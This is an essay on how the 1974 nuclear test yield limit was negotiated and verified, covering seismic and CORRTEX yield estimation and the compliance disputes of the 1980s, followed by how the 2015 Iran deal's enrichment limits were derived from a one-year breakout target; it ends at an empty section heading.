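The 1963 treaty left the superpowers free to test nuclear weapons underground at any yield. Between 1969 and 1973, the United States set off seven underground explosions of more than 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union set off 18, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007). Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the later limit, adds that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. They had much less need for very large tests, so a limit would hinder them less than it would have a few years earlier.

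### From a total ban to a threshold

In early 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a complete halt to underground tests. Under its terms, either side could withdraw if other nuclear states did not join. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, expected China and France to keep testing and dismissed the offer as a maneuver against China. The United States and the Soviet Union then turned to a threshold, a yield that no test could exceed.

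Kissinger asked his staff on March 20 what the threshold would be, and nobody had worked it out. Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff guessed between 5 and 50 kilotons. He warned that such a limit could affect the warheads for Trident, a new submarine-launched missile. Kissinger answered that in that case "we can't do it", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Lodal thought the missile tests would take about two more years.

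The next day Kissinger received a comparison of possible limits from Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a senior State Department adviser, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. They expressed each limit as a seismic magnitude, the strength of the tremor that a test sends through the earth. A limit of magnitude 5.75 would allow tests of about 140 kilotons in hard rock. A limit of 4.5 would allow 5 kilotons in hard rock but 50 in soft rock, which muffles the tremor. Testing in an underground cavity could weaken the tremor further.

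Lodal and Sonnenfeldt called the idea of a threshold "essentially a cosmetic agreement" and thought the highest of these limits would be "an international laughing matter" unless the parties also promised to lower it over time. They nevertheless advised Kissinger to suggest either a very high level or none. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, saw any threshold as a step toward a total ban, and a high one would provoke less opposition.

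By June, American officials had decided to limit a test's yield instead of the size of its tremor. This required the Soviets to supply geological data about their test sites, because the Americans would still have to estimate yields from tremors.

### Who wanted a high limit and who wanted a low one

As Timerbaev remembers it, the Soviet weapons and defense ministries asked for one or two explosions of more than a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The Soviet delegates never pressed for this. It would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend abroad.

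Instead, the Soviets proposed two thresholds. Tests below 5 to 10 kilotons would be unrestricted, and an annual quota would limit tests between that level and a higher one. The Americans rejected the quota because a country could fire several devices together and pass them off as one test. Lodal said testers could combine five to ten devices, and that the United States had done it.

The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for a threshold of magnitude 5.8, according to NonPro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023). By Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's conversion, that is slightly more than 140 kilotons in hard rock. Nixon's formal instructions, which Kissinger issued in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974), required a threshold of at least 100 kilotons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led by Fred Iklé, recommended 75 kilotons, according to van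 der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993).

These officials argued the case in front of Nixon in June. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* shows that they did not split neatly into soldiers against diplomats. Iklé argued that a high threshold would look like no limit at all, and James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, agreed. Schlesinger saw little difference for the United States between 75 and 150 kilotons and thought the lower figure might even be better. He worried more about having any threshold at all. Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads, while the Americans led in small, efficient warheads, so he thought a threshold would keep American designers from developing large warheads while leaving the Soviets free to catch up on small ones. Kissinger thought it would instead stop the Soviets from using their heavier missiles to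 carry more powerful warheads.

Nixon told the meeting, "I never thought that a test ban was any damn good." But the public wanted one, and he expected Congress to hold back American weapons programs anyway, so an equal limit would restrain the Soviets more.

Detectability mattered most for the highest limits under consideration. Kissinger said that yield estimates could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two, which made a 500-kiloton threshold almost meaningless. A test of 750 kilotons or even a megaton might have passed as legal, whereas under a 150-kiloton limit the largest test that could have passed was 300 kilotons.

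### Settling on 150 in Moscow

Kissinger told the June meeting that the American figure was 150 "for now". At the Moscow summit, which began on June 27, he presented 150 kilotons as the American proposal. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted it and called it "a big concession on our part", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the session.

Later accounts are more dramatic. Van der Vink and Paine write that Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and that Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Timerbaev's diary gives a different account, which he heard in 1984 from William Hyland, a former Kissinger aide. In it, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200, and Nixon then insisted on 150. Hyland had been at the Kremlin talks,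 but he was speaking ten years later. The 1974 minutes are better evidence. They show that the Americans had settled on 150 before Nixon left for Moscow, and they fit poorly with the claim that Schlesinger would accept nothing lower.

Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose 150 kilotons mainly because it interfered least with their own weapons program. They judge that foreign seismic stations could readily monitor a limit of 150, 100 or 75 kilotons, so detection cannot explain the negotiators' choice. The 150-kiloton limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because the Soviets could still hold large tests on a remote Arctic island, while large tests in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas and the alternative site in Alaska was politically difficult.

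The two countries concluded a treaty that summer because Nixon and Brezhnev wanted something to sign at their summit and could not agree on limits for strategic missiles. Their delegations wrote most of the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. When Kissinger doubted that the experts could finish the details in time, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, urged them to do it in two days. Nixon and Brezhnev signed on July 3, 1974, a month before Nixon resigned.

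### Almost two years of unrestricted testing

The limit did not take effect until the spring of 1976. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the delay gave negotiators time to write a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission also wanted to wait until July 1976, by which time they expected to finish testing three new warheads. Nixon set January 1976 as the earliest date and instructed both agencies to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons before then.

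Nixon's advisers expected a rush of tests before the limit took effect. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that the Soviets had hurried through their tests before the 1963 treaty took effect, but the CIA saw no sign that they were doing so again. Schlesinger said the United States planned to speed up its own program and concentrate on yields above the threshold.

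Both countries used the window for intense high-yield testing, according to van der Vink and Paine. The American devices had yields of roughly two to seven times the coming limit, or about 300 to 1,050 kilotons. In 1987 the director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, testified that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the yields of the warheads for the new MX and Trident II missiles and of the new B83 bomb. American analysts normally assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

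### Room for accidents

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so some tests aimed at 150 kilotons will come out slightly higher. A strict limit would therefore force designers to aim well below it. To avoid this, the two governments agreed to what people in the field call the "whoops" clause, which tolerates one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

The Soviets proposed the allowance, and Nixon's instructions accepted up to two breaches a year. Schlesinger wanted more, such as one deliberate test above the limit in each of the first three years. Kissinger objected that a quota above the threshold would make the agreement meaningless while it lasted.

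The parties left part of the arrangement as an oral understanding, and the White House later had to decide how to apply it. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft told the agencies that the United States would not distinguish between a device's design yield and its actual yield.

### Closing the way round through peaceful explosions

Both superpowers had used nuclear explosives for civilian engineering, such as digging canals, storing gas underground and raising the output of oil and gas fields. Outsiders could not tell such an explosion from a weapon test, so a government could have tested a large warhead and claimed it was civilian engineering.

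Kissinger and Gromyko argued over this at the summit, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. Gromyko wanted the weapons treaty to take effect whether or not the two sides had reached a separate agreement on peaceful explosions. He feared that the Americans would drag out the talks on peaceful explosions to stop the Soviet program. Kissinger replied that the Senate would never ratify a treaty with such a loophole. The final text promised a separate agreement "as soon as possible" and set no deadline.

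That agreement took from October 1974 to May 1976. In practice it concerned only Soviet explosions, because the United States had carried out its last peaceful nuclear explosion in 1973. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* reported to Kissinger that the Soviets had agreed in principle to a limit on each explosion, provided that the total for a group fired together stayed unlimited. Later they asked for three explosions a year above 150 kilotons. Kissinger said this would make verification impossible, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that discussion.

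The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on May 28, 1976, limits each explosion to 150 kilotons and each group of explosions to 1,500. A country could therefore fire ten charges at the maximum yield together. The individual limit still matters inside a group. Nine charges of 100 kilotons and one of 500 would total 1,400 kilotons, which is within the group limit, but the largest charge would be more than three times the individual limit.

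To prevent this, the treaty let the other side send observers to measure each charge in any explosion or group of explosions with a planned total above 150 kilotons. The observers could not examine the explosive device or ask how it worked. Timerbaev calls this monitoring system completely new in international practice. The Soviet program ended in 1988 after 124 explosions, most of them small.

### Weapons above the limit

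The weapons treaty limited only tests, so neither country had to give up a warhead or bomb of more than 150 kilotons.

They could also develop new ones. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted in March 1974 that a threshold would "inhibit, but not prevent" improvements to larger weapons, because designers could test some changes at reduced yield and calculate the effect at full power. These calculations improved over the following years. The laboratories also used the results of large tests from before 1976 to certify weapons they completed later.

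The treaty ruled out testing new high-yield designs at full power. FAS considers this militarily important because it kept both sides from testing weapons beyond a fraction of a megaton. Van der Vink and Paine say the treaty's effect on arms control was marginal from the start and shrank as missiles became more accurate and needed less explosive power to destroy a target. Schlesinger made a similar point in 1974, when he told Nixon that accuracy mattered more than further work on warheads. The evidence mostly supports the skeptics for the United States. How much the limit hindered the Soviet Union is harder to judge, since its weapons ministry had wanted to keep testing above a megaton.

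The two sides also set no specific limit on the number of tests. At the summit, Brezhnev proposed that each side conduct only "a minimum of tests", and Kissinger agreed in principle. Between the spring of 1976 and the treaty's ratification in 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions, or roughly 16 a year, and the Soviet Union about 278, or roughly 20 a year.

### Fourteen years without ratification

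A country that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, unless it makes clear that it will not ratify. Neither superpower ruled out ratification, and van der Vink and Paine conclude that the treaties bound both countries from the start. Both countries also said they were complying.

US presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan left the treaties unratified for opposite reasons. Carter wanted a complete ban on testing and withdrew them from the Senate. His supporters feared that opponents, who could block a treaty with a third of the Senate plus one vote, would attach conditions that made a full ban harder. Reagan opposed further limits on testing. His administration accused the Soviets of "likely" violations and demanded better ways to measure their tests. Van der Vink and Paine, who favored further limits, argue that this dispute over measurement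 mostly hid a disagreement about whether to restrict testing at all.

The two governments eventually wrote new verification rules. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on September 25, 1990, and they entered into force on December 11. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on October 24, so it never tested a weapon while the treaties were formally in force.

### How moratoria overtook the limit

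The Soviets began a moratorium on all nuclear testing in August 1985 and proposed to make it permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and they resumed testing in February 1987. Public protest in Kazakhstan, home of the main Soviet test site, forced the government to cancel 11 of 18 planned tests in 1989, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

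Mikhail Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992. Later that year the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt over the objections of President George H. W. Bush, and President Clinton extended it in 1993. The 150-kiloton limit no longer had any practical effect, because the countries it bound had stopped testing.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States signed first, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. By April 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified. It still cannot enter into force until several more states, including the United States, ratify it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

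In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. If the United States or Russia did resume underground explosions, the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 treaty would matter again, since neither that treaty nor the 1976 one lapsed when testing stopped. Both countries have also signed the 1996 ban, so an explosive test of any size would raise the question of whether the country was defeating the ban's purpose.

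## Checking from a distance: measuring the yield of nuclear tests

The 1974 treaty limited the yield of an explosion, which is the energy it releases. American monitors could observe only the tremor, from stations outside the Soviet Union and thousands of kilometers from the test sites, so they had to estimate the yield from the tremor's size. American officials argued through the 1980s about whether this method was good enough and whether it showed that the Soviets had cheated.

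### From a tremor to a yield

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, described the method in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). An explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. Monitors relied mainly on P waves, which travel through the earth's interior much as sound travels through air. Distant stations can detect P waves even from small explosions.

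At each station, a seismologist measures the largest swing of the ground, from peak to trough, in the first few seconds of the P wave. This swing, A, is in nanometers (billionths of a meter). The seismologist also measures T, the number of seconds that one full cycle of the wave takes. The magnitude is

M = log (A / T) + B

where B corrects for the distance the wave has traveled. Because the scale is logarithmic, a ground motion ten times as large adds one unit of magnitude.

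One station is not enough because the rock beneath it may strengthen or weaken the signal. Single readings of the same explosion typically differ by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Correcting for each station's known effect on the signal cuts this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging many stations in different directions cuts it further.

The next step turns the average magnitude into a yield, with a formula fitted to explosions whose yields are known. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests and of some French tests in the Sahara, but the Soviets had announced very few of theirs. Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote in *Physics Today* that the United States had published enough Nevada yields to establish the relationship accurately there. One published formula for Nevada, for well-contained explosions below the water table, is

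M = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 5.68 therefore means a yield of about 150 kilotons. A small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield: a reading that is 0.1 too high raises the estimate by about a third.

### The wrong constants for Kazakhstan

The two constants in the formula depend on the rock. The upper mantle, the layer beneath the earth's crust, is unusually hot under Nevada and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies above colder rock that lets them through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. A formula that seismologists published in 1992 for the Soviet site is

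M = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Suppose the Soviets set off exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the Soviet formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. A monitor who wrongly uses the Nevada constants subtracts 3.92 from 6.08 and divides by 0.81, which gives 2.67. That is the logarithm of about 467, so a legal test appears to be more than three times the limit.

Seismologists account for this by subtracting a "bias correction" from the magnitude before they apply the Nevada formula. At 150 kilotons, the gap between the two formulas is 0.40 magnitude units. The table shows the yields a monitor would calculate for three legal Soviet tests with no correction, half the correction and the full correction.

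| True yield (kilotons) | Magnitude | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with a correction of 0.2 | Estimate with a correction of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.72 | 169 | 96 | 54 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 321 | 182 | 103 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 467 | 264 | 150 |

The US government kept its own constants secret, so these figures illustrate the error and do not reproduce official estimates. But the error did occur with an American test. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. According to van der Vink and Paine, applying the Nevada formula to its signal gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

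Surface waves let seismologists estimate the correction without knowing any Soviet yields, because these waves travel near the earth's surface and mostly bypass the hot mantle. When they compared explosions that produced surface waves of equal size, the P-wave magnitudes from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower than those from the Soviet sites.

Even a correct average for the Soviet site could be wrong for a particular test. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, studied 96 presumed explosions at Shagan River, the area near Semipalatinsk where the Soviets held their largest tests after 1976. They compared P waves with Lg waves, which travel through the earth's crust. Relative to the Lg waves, P waves from the southwest of the area were about 0.15 magnitude units stronger than those from the northeast. A monitor who ignored that difference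 could conclude that two equal explosions differed in yield by nearly half.

Ringdal and Marshall also had to calibrate their whole scale against a single explosion, which the Soviets had used in January 1965 to blast out a crater for a reservoir. They took its yield to be 111 kilotons, based on the crater's dimensions. They warned that if the true yield was 10 percent higher, all their other estimates would rise by 10 percent too. Anyone trying to infer the size of an AI training run from outside, say from a data center's power use, would likewise need runs of known size for comparison.

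### What a factor of two means near the limit

The right constants remove the bias but not the scatter. In the 1980s the US State Department put the uncertainty of its estimates at a "factor of two". Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, explains that for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, this means the estimate will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100.

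About half of those estimates will be above 150. A country that carried out twenty tests at exactly the limit would break no rule, but monitors would record about ten apparent violations, most of them small and a few large.

The estimates are just as uncertain when a country cheats. If it tests at 300 kilotons, there is one chance in 40 that the estimate will be 150 or less, and one in 1,600 that two such tests will both pass. Smaller breaches are more likely to pass. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would pass about one time in five, and three in a row would all pass about one time in a hundred.

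These odds hold only if each test's error is independent of the others. A systematic error, such as a wrong constant, shifts every estimate the same way, and a country that knew about one in its favor could exploit it. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore wanted treaties to include ways to reduce such errors. The known error in the Soviet case worked against the Soviet Union by making its tests look too big.

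Officials did not always describe the uncertainty correctly. In 1987 Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine object that the chance of such a misreading is less than one in 40. They also note that the negotiators of 1974 had accepted a rougher method, because their "factor of two" covered only 90 percent of cases. Under the later convention, that factor would have been about 2.5.

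Seismologists could reduce the scatter in their yield estimates by combining measurements from different kinds of wave, whose random errors are independent. If one method has an uncertainty factor of 2, combining two such methods reduces it to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that existing stations could measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 in this way. Setting off a few explosions of known yield at the Soviet site would reduce the factor to 1.3, matching American seismic estimates in Nevada.

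### The charge of "likely" violations

When both countries began to observe the limit in 1976, the US Air Force center that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow firmly denied the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its method needed a bias correction. But the panel wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, so it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. In the example above, a legal 150-kiloton test would still appear to be 264 kilotons after half the correction.

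The government raised the correction several times over the following decade as evidence accumulated. The Reagan administration nevertheless reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for this charge.

The accusers also argued that the Soviets must have exceeded 150 kilotons because the largest explosions at the Kazakh site became markedly bigger about two years after the limit took effect. This assumed that the Soviets had been testing right up to the limit before then. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that they may have started below it, and may later have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site. A similar rise had occurred in the two years before the treaty.

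The agency concluded that the evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method gave estimates above the limit for a similar number of American tests. All the Soviet estimates fell within the range expected, at 90 percent confidence, if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. Statisticians at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory also found that the Soviets appeared to be observing a limit, and that 150 kilotons fitted the data.

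Yield estimates for the six largest Kazakh tests between 1976 and 1986 depended on the method. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues calculated the yields from unclassified data with a correction of 0.35. P waves alone gave an average of 152.7 kilotons, and 176 for the largest test, in December 1981. Adding surface waves, where available, lowered the average to 149.7 and the largest test to 161. These figures could not prove compliance on their own, because Sykes's team had chosen the correction to make P waves agree with surface waves. In 1988 the evidence for the correction was still mostly indirect.

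Administration witnesses told a congressional hearing that the agency's report was flawed. The committee asked for technical evidence and received none. Its chairman then published a rebuke at the front of the hearing record.

### CORRTEX: a cable beside the bomb

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed the Soviets to accept on-site measurements with CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). The system measures how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock in the first few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives a faster wave.

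Workers drill a hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it, to a point deeper than the bomb. As the shock wave expands, it crushes and short-circuits the cable, working upward from the bomb's depth. Instruments on the surface send pulses down the cable and time their return to measure how much cable is left. Analysts can then calculate how far the shock wave has spread at each moment.

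Analysts then compare these distances with a formula based on earlier American tests. One version is

R = 6.29 × W<sup>1/3</sup> × (t / W<sup>1/3</sup>)<sup>0.475</sup>

where R is the radius of the shock wave in meters, W the yield in kilotons and t the time in milliseconds. One millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion, the wave has traveled about 15.1 meters. After a 200-kiloton explosion it has traveled about 15.9. The difference between a legal test and one that is a third over the limit is therefore some 80 centimeters, hundreds of meters underground. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a one-meter error in locating the cable relative to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

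In 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would measure Soviet tests above 50 kilotons to within a factor of 1.3, provided Americans had tested in that kind of rock. It based this prediction on only four Nevada experiments with the CORRTEX cable in a separate hole. Later work for the US arms control agency supported the figure. Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim*, analyzed forty explosions and found an uncertainty of roughly 26 percent above 40 kilotons.

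The formula works only for some rocks and over a short interval. For one small explosion in alluvium (loose sediment), it gave about 60 percent of the true yield. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations that placing a device at one end of its canister could also change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. An inspector would therefore need rules about the size of the canister and the materials around it, and a way to confirm that the other side had followed them.

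CORRTEX was much more intrusive than a distant seismic station. Foreign staff would be at the site for perhaps ten weeks before each test and during the test itself. They would have to examine the outside of the weapon's canister, which could give away design secrets, especially for unusual weapons. Their cables could also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed record of that pulse would reveal how the bomb worked. American engineers designed the equipment not to record the pulse, and the US government decided it could accept Soviet inspectors in Nevada.

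Administration witnesses called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement and therefore better than seismology. Lamb rejects the distinction because both methods record a signal that has passed through rock, and both can give wrong results if analysts misjudge the rock. Measuring the radioactive products of the explosion is more precise than either, with an uncertainty of about 10 percent. But it requires samples from the test site and may reveal the bomb's design, so few people proposed it for checking a treaty.

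CORRTEX also cannot reliably measure explosions below several tens of kilotons, where the cable must be within a few meters of the bomb. It cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to install the cable beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using CORRTEX on a few explosions to calibrate the seismic method, after which inspectors would not need to keep coming back.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

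In 1988 the two governments tried this out. Each invited the other's scientists to its test site to measure one explosion with equipment close to the bomb. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions from far away, so the experiment tested both methods. It also gave each side a seismic recording of an explosion at the other's site whose yield had been measured independently.

The Nevada explosion embarrassed the Americans. They had put CORRTEX cables in the bomb's hole and in a separate one, and the Washington Post reported readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. The State Department insisted that the test had complied. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield. If 140 was correct, CORRTEX had read 11 to 16 percent too high, well within its claimed accuracy. American officials were right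 to treat the excess as measurement error, but their government had been slower to allow for such errors when it judged Soviet tests.

The Soviet explosion took place on September 14. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P waves and surface waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall's own method gave 113 to 117, which they found agreed closely with a range of 115 to 122 quoted in Sykes and Ekstrom's paper. Seismologists thousands of kilometers away agreed to within a few percent, though on a single test.

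In 1989, the Soviets published yields for some of their older explosions, which provided more confirmation. Ringdal (1989) compared these yields with Lg waves recorded in Norway and concluded that the waves could give very accurate estimates for larger tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to release the Soviet yield from the joint experiment and the yields of five earlier tests, although the Soviets had permitted it. Outside scientists therefore had fewer known yields than the government to check their formulas against.

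In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said instead that past evidence suggested a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. This wording left open whether the evidence had been misread.

The treaty's original protocol relied on each side to report the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area. These reports would come only after ratification, and the other side had no independent way to check them. The stricter checks in the 1990 protocols began at a planned yield of 50 kilotons, the level at which the Reagan administration had wanted to use CORRTEX.

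### Was verification the real issue?

Those who thought verification inadequate had a reasonable technical case. Before 1988, the United States had no independently measured yield from a Soviet site and inferred its correction from geology. Barker complained that seismologists had only extrapolations from tests in places far from the Soviet Union. Ringdal and Marshall's finding about the two parts of Shagan River shows that extrapolation could go wrong. The demand for access also worked, since the joint experiment produced measurements that distant stations could not have supplied.

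Van der Vink and Paine saw the dispute as cover for opposition to further limits. They were hardly neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban. But they cite someone from the other side, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, soon after leaving a senior Pentagon post, that officials who hoped to slow the move toward a test ban regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, so working on it took time away from preparing to verify a complete ban.

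The administration also passed up chances to get the data it said it lacked. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The next year, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea. In June 1988 the administration told Congress that such stations would serve "no practical purpose" for comparison with CORRTEX, while complaining that seismologists had too little data to support their claims.

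The doubts about accuracy were therefore partly justified, but they did not justify the accusation of cheating. An uncertain estimate is a reason to calibrate the instrument. William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, came close to treating uncertainty as proof of cheating when he told Congress in 1988 that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say" violations were likely.

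This reflected a disagreement about how much a missed violation would matter. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought that repeated tests above the limit would show up, and that a single undetected test would gain the Soviets little. Barker argued in 1987 that this no longer held. By then Soviet missiles carried smaller warheads, most around 500 kilotons, so even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons could be useful. Van der Vink and Paine replied that better calculations had made such tests less valuable.

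## Working back from a safety margin: uranium enrichment in Iran and missile range in Iraq

The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining between two governments that were each protecting a weapons program. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead first decided how much warning other governments should have if Iran tried to make a bomb, and then worked out how much equipment and uranium Iran could keep.

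Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators aimed to keep the breakout time at 12 months or more for over a decade. They did not try to make breakout impossible because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, American intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that Iran could build nuclear weapons if it chose to. The association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The one-year target was a political judgment about how long other governments would need to respond.

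### From one year to three limits

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5 percent, and uranium for weapons contains about 90 percent. Iran raises the uranium-235 share by spinning a uranium gas, uranium hexafluoride, in centrifuges. The time needed to reach weapon grade depends on the capacity of the centrifuges, the size of the enriched uranium stock, and how far that stock is already enriched, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

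The deal's *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), allowed Iran to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of gas at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.

In *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, calculates how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and the job takes about 4,000 of them starting from natural uranium. Each IR-1 centrifuge at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, produced about 0.79 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need about 12 months.

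But Iran did not have to start from natural uranium. In November 2015 it held 8,306 kilograms of gas enriched to about 3.5 percent, and 1,053 kilograms were enough for one bomb. Bringing that amount to weapon grade would take only about 955 units of enrichment work, because Iran had already done most of the enrichment.

| Centrifuges running | Months to one bomb's worth, from natural uranium | Months to one bomb's worth, from gas at 3.5 percent |
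|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 6,104 (installed under the deal) | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5,060 (enriching under the deal) | 12 | 2.9 |

A limit on centrifuges alone would therefore have failed, because with its old stockpile and only 5,060 centrifuges, Iran would still have been less than three months from a bomb's worth of uranium. A 300-kilogram limit on the stockpile alone would also have fallen short. That amount is about 28 percent of what one bomb needs, and Iran could have made the rest from natural uranium with 9,000 centrifuges in a little over five months, according to the Wisconsin Project's figures.

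Those two limits alone would have left a gap, because a kilogram of highly enriched gas is far more useful to a bomb maker than a kilogram at 3.67 percent. According to the Arms Control Association, reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapon grade. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran held about 200 kilograms of gas at 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb. With 5,060 centrifuges, it could have enriched 300 kilograms of that gas to weapon grade in little more than a month.

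Like standard displacement, the stockpile limit needed rules about what not to count. Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors did not count. Fuel made in Iran was excluded only if a technical group agreed that Iran could not easily turn it back into gas. The commission of the deal's parties also exempted some material without publishing the amounts.

### How firm the year was

The Wisconsin Project's estimate of 12 months leaves out the 300 kilograms of enriched uranium that Iran could keep. With that stockpile included, the same method gives about nine and a half months. The Washington Institute had raised a similar doubt before the deal, when press reports suggested that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges. It estimated nine months if Iran started from natural uranium, or seven to eight if Iran also kept 500 kilograms of enriched uranium gas.

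Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, used a more realistic model. They adjusted the simple calculation with computer simulations of Iran's actual machines, which break down and run inefficiently, and they assumed a bomb needs 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium instead of the Wisconsin Project's 16. They estimated that in January 2016, when the limits took effect, breakout would take 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1 machines from storage. If it also brought back about 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m machines, the time fell to seven or eight months. The US Department of Energy had left the IR-2m out of its estimate, although Albright and Burkhard thought Iran would probably use it.

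The deal had required Iran to store those machines at Natanz, under seal and surveillance, but not to destroy them. On any of these estimates, the limits made Iran's breakout time several times longer, but they guaranteed a full year only if the machines stayed in storage. Buhl and colleagues' safety margin for AI models depends on a similar forecast of how much a model's capabilities could improve within a year through better tools and prompting.

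Breakout time also excludes the time needed to turn uranium into a weapon. Former American officials estimated that this step would take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association, and a leaked Israeli assessment in June 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and about two years for a bomb. Governments still focused on the uranium because a state can hide the later steps more easily.

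### What inspectors could see

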